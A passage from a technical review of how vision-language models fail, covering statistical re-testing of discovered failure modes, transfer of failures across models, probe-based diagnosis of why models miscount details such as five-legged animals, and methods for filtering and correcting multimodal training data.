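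10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.163

So about 16% of such sets look like failure modes. By the same calculation, a set with a true failure rate of 70% misses the threshold 16% of the time.

False passes add up over a search. Suppose that 20 of the 200 sets have a true failure rate of 80% and the other 180 have a rate of 30%. On average, 19 of the first group and 29 of the second pass, so about 60% of the discoveries are false. Using ten images per set would cut the chance of a false pass from 16% to about 5%, but the same budget would cover only 100 sets.

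Statisticians call the underlying problem the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, describes how a selected winner's measured result tends to exceed its true value. The remedy is to discard the scores used for selection and test the selected sets again.

Such a re-test confirmed the driving failures but not most of the indoor ones:

| Model | Beam search: sets above threshold | Beam search: fresh images | Gaussian process: sets above threshold | Gaussian process: fresh images |
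|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, medium thinking | 13.2% | 51.5% | 4.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.4% | 2.2% | 5.5% | 74.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.6% | 49.0% | 3.5% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 4.4% | 33.5% | 1.5% | 42.0% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 6.1% | 17.0% | 1.0% | 42.5% |

Chaudhary and colleagues call beam search the more effective method indoors, based on the search scores. On fresh images, however, the sets found by the Gaussian process search had higher failure rates in seven of the eight combinations of model and thinking level. Some of the low rates arose because the re-test included sets that had never met the search threshold. For GLM, the Gaussian process search found only two sets above the threshold, so the other eight of the ten it re-tested had not qualified.

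For Claude Sonnet, beam search reported roughly 15 failure modes, but the model failed on only 2.2% of fresh images from the ten worst. Chance alone can't explain this gap. Even with a true failure rate of 10%, the model would get three of five images wrong less than 1% of the time, so 200 sets of five would produce about two false discoveries. Probably either the images or questions differed between the search and the re-test, or the five images in each set were not independent.

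A separate experiment on Gemini also casts doubt on the indoor results. When the team doubled the sample to ten images per set, the share of sets above the threshold fell from 24.7% to zero for beam search and from 10.0% to 6.0% for the Gaussian process. The 24.7% is nearly twice the 13.2% in the main results for the same settings, so results may vary a lot between runs.

A re-test should report a confidence interval as well as a failure rate. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe a programming language for such tests in *Lumos*. The developer fixes a condition in advance, and the program draws independent random samples and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities. Three failures in five samples give a 95% interval of 15% to 95%, which provides almost no information, while 20 failures in 20 give 83% to 100%. Using this method, they found that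 a Qwen-VL model gave wrong and unsafe answers at least 90% of the time on right turns in rain.

Testing on new images won't expose a wrong labeling rule, because the rule will mark the same correct answers as failures again. Two of Revelio's developers reviewed 200 indoor images, including 21 that the target model was marked wrong on. Ten of the 21 were clear failures. In four others, the image didn't show what it was supposed to. In the remaining seven, the label was debatable, because the rules say a covered outlet near a toddler poses no shock risk, but the cover was often hard to see. Covered outlets appear in many of the worst indoor sets, so a person should check those images before anyone trains a model to treat covered outlets as safe.

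### Failures that transfer between models

Searching every model separately is expensive, so it would help if one model's failure modes also applied to others. Chaudhary and colleagues took the ten worst sets that the Gaussian process search had found for Gemini 3 Flash at medium thinking and tried them on four other models, with 20 images per set:

| Model | Random driving sets | Gemini's worst driving sets | Random indoor sets | Gemini's worst indoor sets |
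|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.1% | 76.0% | 0.7% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 26.8% | 86.0% | 0.9% | 17.0% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 37.7% | 84.0% | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.1% | 88.0% | 2.2% | 28.0% |

The driving failures transferred strongly to other models, so one model's failures are a good starting point for testing another, though they can't reveal weaknesses that only the second model has. The indoor failures transferred less well, and those found by beam search hardly transferred at all, with failure rates of 0% to 2.3% on the other models. One indoor exception combined an upright glass, a standing toddler and a closed cabinet, a safe scene that every model classified as dangerous at least 65% of the time.

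Failures that transfer between models may come from the simulator they share, CARLA, rather than from a shared weakness that would also appear in real traffic. The second town was among the five hardest conditions for all six combinations of model and thinking level analysed. A town isn't a hazard in itself, so something about how CARLA draws it may be misleading the models. Distant debris may also be hard for anyone to see in the rendered image.

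In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether failures in simulated car interiors also occur in reality. They rendered scenes with features such as a loose suitcase, an unfastened seat belt or a baby seat facing backwards. They used a genetic search, which changes single features, recombines the scenes that caused the most errors and rewards variety. A BMW prototype made at least one error in 66.5% of the scenes from this search, compared with 37.2% of random ones.

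The team then rebuilt 53 of the scenes in a real car, with three volunteers and a baby doll, and showed both versions to a lighter BMW prototype. For 89% of the features, the prototype was right about both versions or wrong about both. That is encouraging, but the figure includes easy features it got right in both versions, so it doesn't show what share of the simulated failures recurred in the real car. Scenes with a suitcase in the back, or with a black belt over a black shirt, caused much of the disagreement.

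Chaudhary and colleagues left out genetic search and reinforcement learning because they expected both to need too many model calls. But the genetic search by Sorokin and colleagues needed only about 290 to 610 tests per run on question answering, so a direct comparison that includes genetic search would be worthwhile.

### Hazards that models recognise but ignore

A set of conditions tells a developer when a model fails but not whether it saw the hazard. To find out, Chaudhary and colleagues added true-or-false statements to the prompt. For each condition in the scene, one statement says that it is present and another says that it is absent. The recognition rate is the share of these statements that the model judges correctly, so guessing gives 50%. The team compared this with the failure rate across all the scenes containing the condition. These are some of the results for Gemini at medium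 thinking:

| Condition | Recognition rate | Failure rate of scenes containing it |
|---|---|---|
| Large container close ahead | 97.6% | 27.0% |
| Green light | 94.7% | 22.4% |
| Barrier far ahead | 38.5% | 24.5% |
| Approaching an intersection | 20.9% | 27.0% |
| Tipped glass (indoors) | 99.8% | 27.5% |
| Running child (indoors) | 98.6% | 24.4% |

The team infers that Gemini recognised the container and the tipped glass but drew the wrong conclusion from them, whereas it often failed to recognise the intersection. Claude Haiku recognised most driving conditions, but for most of them it still failed at least 80% of the scenes that included them. This is good evidence that recognition isn't enough. But the recognition and failure rates are separate averages, so the failures could come mostly from scenes in which the model recognised the container and missed something else. Counting the scenes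 in which it recognised every condition and still chose wrongly would settle this.

The team also looked for pairs of conditions that are worse together. If conditions A and B cause failures independently, at rates F(A) and F(B), the expected rate for both is

F(A) + F(B) − F(A) × F(B)

Scenes with a distant barrier under clouds had a failure rate of 65.0%, compared with an expected 49.4%. Scenes with a traffic cone and a nearby container had a failure rate of only 5.7%, compared with an expected 39.7%. The first rate comes from four sets and the second from seven, and the formula tends to overestimate failure rates. If the failure rate were 25% for every scene, whatever it contained, the formula would predict 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.0625 = 43.75% for any pair of conditions, and the real rate of 25% would look as if the two conditions cancelled each other out. Pairs that fail less often than expected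 are therefore less surprising than they seem.

### Changing the image and the text together

Revelio varies the scene but keeps the driving prompt fixed. Some failures appear only when the picture and the wording both change. *VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, October 2026) searches for these by starting from a question that the model answers correctly and making small changes that shouldn't affect the answer.

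To alter an image, the program first has an encoder divide it into a grid of 32 by 32 cells and label each cell with one of 8,192 reusable visual codes. It then swaps each of the 15 most common codes in the image for another and has a decoder redraw the image, which changes features such as shading and texture. One language model paraphrases the text, another replaces individual words, and the program keeps the versions closest to the original. Filters then remove changes that probably alter the right answer.

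For each combination, the program compares four inputs: the original, the new image with the old text, the old image with the new text, and both changes together. It counts a joint failure only if the model gets the first three right and the last one wrong. It passes all four images through the encoder and decoder, because redrawing an image can change details even when no edit is made.

In one example, the model answered "brown" to the question "What color are the donuts?" It still answered "brown" when the program changed only the shading of the donuts, or only the wording of the question, to "Which color do these donuts have?" When the program made both changes, the model answered "yellow".

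The edit may change the correct answer, so a changed response isn't necessarily a failure. A second model, acting as judge, first checks whether the original answer is still correct, without seeing the target model's response, and then checks whether the response is wrong. It confirmed 81.7% of 148,314 suspected failures and found that the correct answer had changed in another 14.8%. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 89–95% of a sample of the confirmed failures.

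Duan and colleagues tested four older models built for specific tasks and four general-purpose ones. On the general-purpose models, 112 to 250 of every 1,000 combinations of changes caused a joint failure. Questions about images produced the most, and Qwen3-VL-32B had 20–29% fewer than Qwen3-VL-8B. The program tries many variants of the same question, so these figures are not ordinary failure rates. With 1,000 combinations per question, it found at least one joint failure for 98% of the questions put to the older models. The two commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were tested on only 38 to 45 questions per task, and both are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

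A joint failure doesn't always mean that the two changes interact. Each may push the model some way towards a wrong answer, so that only both together push it over the line. To separate the two cases, Duan and colleagues use the margin η, which is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. If the effects simply add up, then

predicted η for both changes = η with the new image + η with the new text − η for the original

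Suppose the margin is 2.0 for the original, 0.8 with the new image and 0.9 with the new text. The predicted margin is 0.8 + 0.9 − 2.0 = −0.3, so adding the two effects is enough to explain the failure. If the single changes leave margins of 1.5 and 1.2 instead, the predicted margin is +0.7, and a wrong answer must come from an interaction. On the older models, only 16.5% of the joint failures were interactions. In most of the others, the model had passed each single test with a reduced margin, which can't be detected by recording only whether answers are right or wrong.

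## Working out why a failure happens

When a model keeps answering "four" to pictures of five-legged dogs, the right repair depends on how far the information about the fifth leg got. There are four main possibilities, each with its own test:

| Explanation | Test | Result to expect |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder lost the detail | Probe the encoder | The probe cannot find the detail either |
| The encoder kept the detail, but the language model does not use it | Probe the encoder, then replace the image with a text description | The probe succeeds, and the model succeeds only with the text |
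| A language prior overrides the detail | Altered images and a blind control | Errors match the usual answer, which the model also gives without the image |
| The model has the right answer, but its output goes wrong | Repeated sampling and a different answer format | The right answer appears in some samples or in another format |

More than one explanation can apply. A prior, for example, may be the reason why the language model ignores a detail.

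A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors while the model itself stays frozen. For an internal vector h, a typical probe computes

p(five legs | h) = σ(w · h + b)

where training sets the weights w and the offset b. If the probe works on new pictures, the vectors contain information that separates the two cases. A failed probe is weaker evidence, because it may have read the vectors in the wrong way. Many probes average the vectors of all patches, so a leg that covers 3 of 625 visual tokens contributes less than 0.5% of the average. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that probes that weighted or summed the patch vectors recovered exact counts that averaging probes had missed.

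A text description used in place of the image should contain the evidence without stating the answer, as in "The dog has two front legs, two hind legs and another leg under its belly." If the model then answers "five", it can do the addition, and the failure lies in how it gets the information from the image. Descriptions can easily reveal too much or too little. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reduces this risk by using four subjects that already have standard notations in both text and images.

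The question in the blind control has to name the animal, because a model without the image can infer very little from "How many legs does this animal have?" The wrong answers matter more than the score here, because a low blind score, such as GPT-6 Astra's on Humanity's Sixth Sense, doesn't explain the errors a model makes when it can see the images.

### A five-legged dog, test by test

*Vision Language Models are Biased* contains results for three of the five tests. The results on altered images suggest that the models rely on a prior, because nearly all the wrong answers were the animal's usual number of legs. Poor counting alone would have produced a wider spread of errors, and all five models counted correctly in the unaltered pictures.

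The team probed the encoder of LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model. They trained probes to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones and tested the probes on 696 new pictures. They did the same with drawings of four or five rectangles, for which the model has no usual number to rely on. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Source of the answer | Animals | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder | 95.3% | 99.4% |
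| Probe after the connector | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| Probe on the last layer of the language model | 89.1% | 100.0% |
| The model itself | 49.7% | 65.5% |

The model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals, although its encoder had apparently preserved the information about the extra leg. But it also got a third of the rectangles wrong, so its prior that animals have four legs can't be the only problem. The model fails to use visual information even when no prior conflicts with it.

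The animal probe may have partly learned to recognise traces of editing, because an image generator made the five-legged animals by editing images of four-legged ones. Testing the probe on four-legged animals with some other edit, such as a longer tail, would show whether it did.

**Repeated sampling** suggests that random variation in the output plays a small part in the failures. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o4-mini each made five attempts at the whole test, which also includes altered logos, flags and game boards. On average, 17.9% of the answers were right, and at least one of the five was right for 26.6% of the questions. The models gave their most common answer 92.8% of the time.

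For the text replacement, a developer would replace the picture with the description of the dog above. If the model answers "five", more practice at adding won't help. If it still answers "four", the prior is strong enough to override text as well as images, and a better encoder won't help. For the blind control, the developer would ask how many legs a dog has without showing a picture. A model with a prior should answer "four", the same wrong answer it gave for the picture.

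Another experiment shows why the developer should repeat the diagnosis after weakening the prior. The team showed two models labelled examples of a normal and a five-legged animal, then warned them that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%. For o4-mini, the share of answers giving the usual number fell from 97.3% to 13.0%, but accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%. Most of its answers were now a different wrong number, which revealed a second failure that the prior had hidden.

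### The same failure in newer models

The problem persists in newer models. The original team found that GPT-5 counted 4.8% of the altered legs correctly and Grok 4 counted 2.6%. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) then tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of images. The two images in each pair differ only in the number of one part, such as a rabbit's ears.

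With four answer options, the models averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Of the models' errors on altered images, 77% gave the usual number. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on normal images (96.9%) but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right, so accuracy on normal images can't show whether a model is counting or recalling the usual number.

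Alzahrani and colleagues also replaced names such as "parrot" in the questions with "animal". This barely changed the results, and they conclude that the bias must start on the visual side. The experiment shows that the name in the question doesn't trigger the bias. But a model can recognise a parrot in the picture and then apply what it learned about parrots from text, so the bias could still come from the language model.

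Several changes helped a little. Blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy on altered images by 4.3 points, and so did a warning that counts might be unrealistic. Letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8 points.

The most direct test of whether the models had information they were not using was to increase the language model's attention to the counted parts, whose locations were known. This added only 3.3 points on average, even with the best of 12 settings for each model. The models therefore had some usable information that they were not using, but most of the 42-point gap remains unexplained. Some of it is probably due to the ordinary difficulty of counting, because accuracy on altered images fell from 69% for counts of two to 20% for counts of seven or more.

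### Evidence that encoders lose details

The best-known evidence that the encoder is at fault comes from MMVP, the test introduced in *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024). It has 300 questions about 150 pairs of pictures, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The pictures in each pair have a similarity above 0.95 under CLIP but below 0.6 under DINOv2, an encoder trained without text. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly, so guessing would give 25%.

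People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, while every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored worse than random guessing. The team also sorted the questions into nine visual patterns and found that LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which are both built on CLIP, tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. Larger versions of CLIP did clearly better on only two of the patterns.

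These results don't prove that CLIP lost the details. A correlation across nine patterns is weak evidence, and the same gaps in training data could cause both sets of failures. The similarity score also compares one summary vector per picture, whereas LLaVA passes its language model a vector for every patch, so a detail missing from the summary vector could still be present in the patch vectors.

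Changing the encoder is a stronger test. Mixing DINOv2's features with those from LLaVA's own encoder improved the model's performance on MMVP but made it worse at following instructions. Alternating the visual tokens from the two encoders improved its vision without weakening its instruction following. This suggests that the encoder was at least part of the problem for these questions.

Other studies find that the encoder keeps the information needed to answer correctly. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) used probes to show that information about whether two circles overlap was present both before and after the connector, although the models often answered wrongly. In *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), a study of how models judge the slant of textured surfaces, a probe on a Qwen encoder predicted one measure of slant almost perfectly (R² = 0.988, where 1 is perfect), but the models'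 own judgements were poor.

The two sets of results are compatible, because an encoder may preserve the slant of a large surface but lose the direction a small dog is facing. A developer therefore needs to probe for the specific detail that the model gets wrong. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answers with probes on the encoder, the connector and the language model, which helps locate the stage where the information is lost.

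### Can a connector translate everything?

The model may also fail to use a detail because the connector never learned to translate it. In *Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue that no linear map can align the two kinds of representation. They set out the mathematics in a longer paper, *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026).

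Let vᵢ be the vision vector for concept i, averaged over many pictures, and wᵢ its text vector. A linear map T with T(vᵢ) = wᵢ for every concept exists if and only if every relation

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + … = 0

also holds when text vectors replace the vision vectors. For example, suppose that v(zebra) = v(horse) + v(stripes). Because T is linear, T(v(zebra)) must equal T(v(horse)) + T(v(stripes)). If w(zebra) is not w(horse) + w(stripes), no such T exists.

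Gideoni and colleagues tested relations between concepts with 15,455 analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". Text models ranked the right concept among the ten closest more than 75% of the time, while vision models did so less than 45% of the time. The team concludes that no linear map can preserve the concepts.

However, under the theorem, an exact linear map from vision to text requires relations among vision vectors to hold among text vectors too. The experiment mainly found relations that hold in text but fail in vision, which rule out an exact linear map from text to vision. A connector maps vision to text, and most current connectors aren't linear. The analogy result therefore shows that the two kinds of representation differ, but not that a connector can't translate between them.

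A training experiment gives more direct evidence. The team removed a few concepts, such as pizza and umbrella, from the paired image-text data used to train LLaVA-1.5-7B. The encoder, which had been trained only on labelled pictures, and the language model had each already learned these concepts. The combined model named them in 21.5% of the test pictures, compared with 87.3% after training on the full data. A model can therefore fail on a concept that both of its parts have learned if its training never linked the two.

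The team also trained 37 LLaVA models that differed only in their encoder. Models whose encoder was better aligned with the language model tended to do better on MMVP and on the altered pictures from *Vision Language Models are Biased*. Alignment was almost uncorrelated with scores on two reasoning tests. These results suggest that better alignment might reduce the failures, but Gideoni and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown this. The encoders were also trained differently, which could affect both alignment and accuracy.

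### Information that never reaches the answer

A model can fail to use a visual detail in its answer even when the detail has reached its language model. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) gave models two images and asked which of four marked places in one matched a marked place in the other. When the images contained exact copies of squiggly shapes, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% of the questions correctly, while a probe on the vector from which the model produces its answer got 64% right.

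A model that favours the letter A could show the same gap, even if it had worked out the right answer. To test this, Zhang used separate questions to fit a correction to the probabilities of the four letters. A gap of 21 points remained, so a simple preference for certain letters wasn't the cause. For the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B, though, the correction removed a small gap on shapes with familiar names. Repeated sampling can miss this kind of output error, because a model with a strong letter preference may give the same wrong letter every time.

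The result was different when the models had to match corresponding parts of different objects in photographs. Qwen3-VL-8B got 43.8% right, and the probe at the answer position did no better (43.3%). But comparing the visual tokens directly scored about 16 points higher than the probe. The information was in the language model but hadn't reached the answer position.

Zhang then tested whether the squiggle signal found by the probe affected the answer. Removing it, or making it two or four times as strong, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. A probe can therefore find a correct answer that has no effect on the model's output. Likewise, the 89.1% probe result from the last layer of LLaVA-OneVision-S shows that information about the legs is present, but not that the model uses it to answer.

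### Diagnosis before the model answers

If internal vectors reveal the cause of a failure, a system could choose a remedy before the model writes anything. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) tried this with questions that require outside knowledge, such as which country a palace is in. They tested four open models and dropped questions that any of them could answer with a blank image.

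Their procedure labels each failure through a series of tests:

1. **Does the model recognise the subject?** It must say yes to the correct name and no to three wrong ones. If it fails on the original picture, the label is "unknown entity". If it passes but fails after the team degrades the picture, the label is "visual-evidence failure".
2. **Does it answer the original question correctly?** If so, there is nothing to repair.
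3. **Does it answer correctly when the question names the subject?** If so, the label is "unrecallable fact", because the model knew the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the picture. Otherwise, the label is "unknown fact".

Excluding the deliberately degraded pictures, unknown facts made up 37–64% of all cases, depending on the model and dataset. Unrecallable facts made up 13–21%, and unknown entities 6–26%.

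The team then trained probes to predict the result of each test from the model's state before it answered. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve (100 is perfect), averaged over the four models.

| Prediction | Best probe | Random guess |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model recognises the subject | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Whether the picture is degraded or the subject unknown | 97.0 | 31.4 |
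| Whether the model will answer correctly | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Whether a missing fact is unknown or unrecallable | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The probes were useful for predicting success but could barely distinguish the two kinds of missing fact. The score of 97.0 probably overstates the probe's ability, because the probe compared artificially degraded pictures with clean ones and could succeed by detecting the damage.

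Finally, the team used the predictions to choose a remedy. GPT-5 repaired the picture, identified the subject, rewrote the question or supplied relevant facts, and the original model answered again. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points. Much of the gain came from questions for which GPT-5 supplied facts, so the improvement reflects GPT-5's knowledge as well as the diagnosis. To separate these effects, the team could give every question the same help and compare the results.

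### Choosing a fix

Repeated sampling, blind controls and altered images work on any model, so they are sensible places to start. Probes require access to the model's internals.

- **The encoder lost the detail:** give the model a larger or cropped image, retrain the encoder or add another one. Further training of the language model alone can't recover information it never receives.
- **The language model does not use the detail:** train the connector or language model on examples that require it. Zhang recovered 25 to 28 points on matching parts of objects by training only the attention components that compare the images, about 0.02% of the model's parameters. If the detail does reach the decision, as with the driving hazards that Gemini appeared to recognise but ignore, the examples should teach the right action.
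- **A language prior overrides the detail:** train on pictures in which the usual answer is wrong, or make the model locate each part before counting. Moondream-2B, a small model trained to point at objects, counted 74% of the altered animals' legs correctly in *Vision Language Models are Biased*.
- **The output goes wrong:** change the answer format, correct a preference for certain letters or compare several samples. If the right answer appears only occasionally, reinforcement learning can make it more likely.

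## Filtering and correcting the training data

Training data can cause failures as well as fix them. A model trained on captions that mention objects missing from the image learns to do the same, and a model trained on few examples with the answer "no" gets little practice giving that answer. Developers can look for such patterns in the data and correct them before retraining the model.

### How data teaches failures

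Many image-text pairs come from the web, where the text is often vague or wrong. Shu and colleagues note that some captions are entirely unrelated to the picture. Training on these pairs rewards the model for mentioning things that aren't in the picture.

Machine-written text adds its own errors. LLaVA's developers had GPT-4 write 158,000 training examples from captions and object positions, without seeing the pictures. *HalluciDoctor* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) estimated that 28.1% of the sentences in this data mention an object that isn't in the picture. The figure is approximate because an object detector supplied the labels.

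Other training questions are answerable without the picture, so a model can learn to rely on its language prior. Objects that nearly always appear together create a similar shortcut: if most roads in the data have cars on them, the model may mention a car whenever it sees a road. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measures such links with pointwise mutual information:

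PMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of concepts x and y is positive when they appear in the same caption more often than chance would predict. The study relates the PMI of concept pairs in pretraining captions to the accuracy of CLIP and of larger models built on it.

Captions also leave things out. Nobody captions a beach photograph "no penguins", and few people count the umbrellas. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, call this reporting bias. They searched three training collections for keywords such as "left of", then checked samples by hand to estimate how many examples really express each kind of information:

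| Training data | Position | Counting | Negation | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B (web captions) | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Molmo | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

For comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION captions. Collecting more captions of the same kind doesn't change these shares. Across 32 CLIP models of different sizes, trained on up to two billion pairs, more computation barely reduced the error rate on negation. It stayed near 87%, worse than the 75% expected from guessing.

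### Dropping pairs that do not match

The standard filter for web data uses CLIP to turn each image and its caption into vectors, then drops pairs whose cosine similarity is below a threshold. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), this discards most of the raw data, and developers choose the threshold that gives the best results on a particular set of benchmarks.

A CLIP filter takes little compute, but it has CLIP's weaknesses. Since CLIP represents "a few cups" and "many cups" almost identically, a caption with the wrong quantity can easily pass. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data*, trained a small vision-language model to do the scoring instead. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote its training captions, which ranged from unrelated to accurate and included some with a single wrong property. The classifier correctly classified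 94.8% of similar synthetic examples, though real web captions may be harder.

The classifier scores 130 pairs a second, about the same as CLIP, so a pool of 128 million pairs would take about 11 days on the same hardware. When the classifier and a strong CLIP-based filter each kept 30% of the pool, models trained on the classifier's selection averaged 31.3% on five question-answering tests, compared with 28.7% for those trained on the CLIP-based filter's selection. This compares two filters, so it doesn't measure the benefit of filtering itself.

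The quality of the filtered data depends on three numbers: the share of bad items b, the share of bad items that the filter detects d, and the share of good items that it wrongly removes a. The share of bad items left is

b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − a)]

Suppose a collection has 400,000 items and 15% are bad. A filter with d = 80% and a = 10% gives:

| | Before | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
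| Bad items | 60,000 | 48,000 | 12,000 |
| Good items | 340,000 | 34,000 | 306,000 |
| All items | 400,000 | 82,000 | 318,000 |

Filtering reduced the share of bad items from 15% to 3.8%, but 41% of the removed items were good. If only 2% of the collection had been bad, 86% of the removed items would have been good. A second pass with the same filter would therefore remove many more good items for each bad one than the first pass did.

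The average false-alarm rate can also hide the loss of rare concepts. A scorer trained on few images of an unusual musical instrument may give a correct caption for that instrument a low score. If 4,000 of the good items show rare objects and the filter removes 60% of them, their share of the collection falls from 1% to 0.5%, even though the overall false-alarm rate is still 10%. Developers should therefore check removal rates separately for rare objects, languages and types of image.

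One remedy is to preserve variety when selecting data. The *Ruyi2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes grouping similar items and choosing dissimilar ones from each group, which makes rare concepts more likely to remain in the training data.

Another approach is to filter less. In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) combined more than 200 sources into 24 million training samples and used models to rate every exchange for formatting, relevance and dependence on the image. In their experiments, keeping a broad mixture worked better than filtering aggressively by these ratings. They had already removed corrupted files and malformed text, so the result isn't evidence against basic cleaning.

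### Removing questions that do not need the picture

The simplest test is a blind control, in which models try to answer the training questions without the picture. *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025) ran three models twice each on 2,118 questions this way and dropped any question that at least one model got right both times, which left 691.

Lucky guesses can make this filter too strict. On a two-choice question, a model that guesses independently each time has a one-in-four chance of being right twice. With three such models, the filter would remove 58% of good questions (1 − (3/4)³). Open-ended questions largely avoid this problem.

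The filter can also reverse a bias. If it removes every question about dogs with four legs because "four" is easy to guess, the model could learn from the remaining data that the answer is never four. A developer should keep some ordinary cases alongside the unusual ones.

A graded score avoids the all-or-nothing decision. Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, define visual information gain as

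VIG = L(answer | question) − L(answer | question, image)

where L is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. To compute the first term, they blur the picture. For the answer "A white cat sitting on the floor next to his bowl", VIG was 0.92 with a matching picture, 0.41 with a cat that wasn't white, and −0.52 with a dog. The score therefore detects mismatched pictures as well as unnecessary ones. Lee and Hwang keep the highest-scoring examples and train only on the tokens that benefit most from the image, such as colours. They report better performance than with the full data.

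Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Question Really Matter?*, remove the question instead of the picture. A frozen model judges whether an answer is valid, once with the question and once without:

CVS = log [P(yes | image, question, answer) / P(yes | image, answer)]

They keep items for which the question makes "yes" more likely and "no" less likely. From these they choose the items with the lowest scores, because they assume a model can solve high-scoring questions through language habits.

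Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on the chosen items from Vision-Flan, a collection of 187 tasks, worked better than using random subsets of the same size at 5%, 10% and 15% of the data. With 15%, the model's average score was 4.8% higher than with all the data. The highest-scoring items did worse than random ones at 10% and 15%. These results are good evidence that the choice of items matters, but the test never removes the picture, so it doesn't show that the chosen questions need the picture. The model also dates from 2023. On The Cauldron, a collection with many repetitive questions, methods that select for variety did slightly better when they kept 30% or 50% of the data.

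Filters of this kind can remove useful material that depends little on the image. In Wiedmann and colleagues' ratings, mathematics data scored low on visual dependence, so a strict threshold would remove much of it.

### Rewriting captions

Rewriting keeps the picture and corrects the text. HalluciDoctor, Yu and colleagues' method from 2023, checks LLaVA's machine-written answers in five steps:

1. A parser extracts the objects, attributes and relations that the text mentions.
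2. ChatGPT writes a question about each one.
3. Three vision-language models answer the question from the picture.
4. A program scores how well each answer agrees with the text, from 0 to 1, and averages the three scores. An average below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.
5. ChatGPT deletes the hallucinated detail and repairs the sentence.

Suppose the text mentions traffic lights and the three agreement scores are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. The average is 0.4, so the method removes the mention. If the traffic lights were in the image but so small that only one model detected them, the method has removed a correct detail of the kind that models tend to miss.

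The rewriting reduced the share of sentences naming an absent object from 28.1% to 8.3% and shortened the text by about 9%. Yu and colleagues then trained MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl on the 158,000 original examples and on the same number of corrected ones. With the corrected data, the share of sentences naming an absent object fell from 35.0% to 19.6% in MiniGPT-4's descriptions and from 32.6% to 22.2% in mPLUG-Owl's. Both models also scored higher on a general test, so they hadn't simply learned to say less. The method requires three model answers for every detail in the data.

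Deleting errors doesn't add the information that people leave out. Kamath and colleagues tried to obtain it by changing the instructions to human annotators. They gave different instructions for the same 100 photographs and counted the captions that expressed each kind of information:

| Instructions | Position | Counting | Negation | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MSCOCO instructions | 8% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
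| Explicit request for all four | 14% | 39% | 52% | 44% |

Asking for longer captions didn't have this effect. It mostly produced more of what people already tended to mention.

To see whether the higher share would help a model, Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on two sets of about 26,000 examples, one with 6.9% counting data and the other with 39%. The models scored 50.7% and 54.4% on a counting test, compared with 49.8% before fine-tuning. The model trained on more counting data answered only about 19 more of the 507 questions correctly than the other fine-tuned model. The counting examples came from an existing dataset, so the experiment tests the proportion of counting data, not the new captions.

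### Adding questions whose answer is "no"

In 2023, most instruction data described only what was present, and models tended to answer "yes" to everything. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, responded with LRV-Instruction, a set of 400,000 examples written by GPT-4 from detailed annotations. Its negative questions come in three kinds:

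- **Absent objects:** the question mentions something that isn't in the picture.
- **Wrong attributes:** the object is there, but the question gives it the wrong colour or another false property.
- **Wrong knowledge:** the question changes a name, date or event in the picture's caption.

Ten annotators checked 500 examples and found 85% of the answers acceptable, so the corrective data had many errors of its own.

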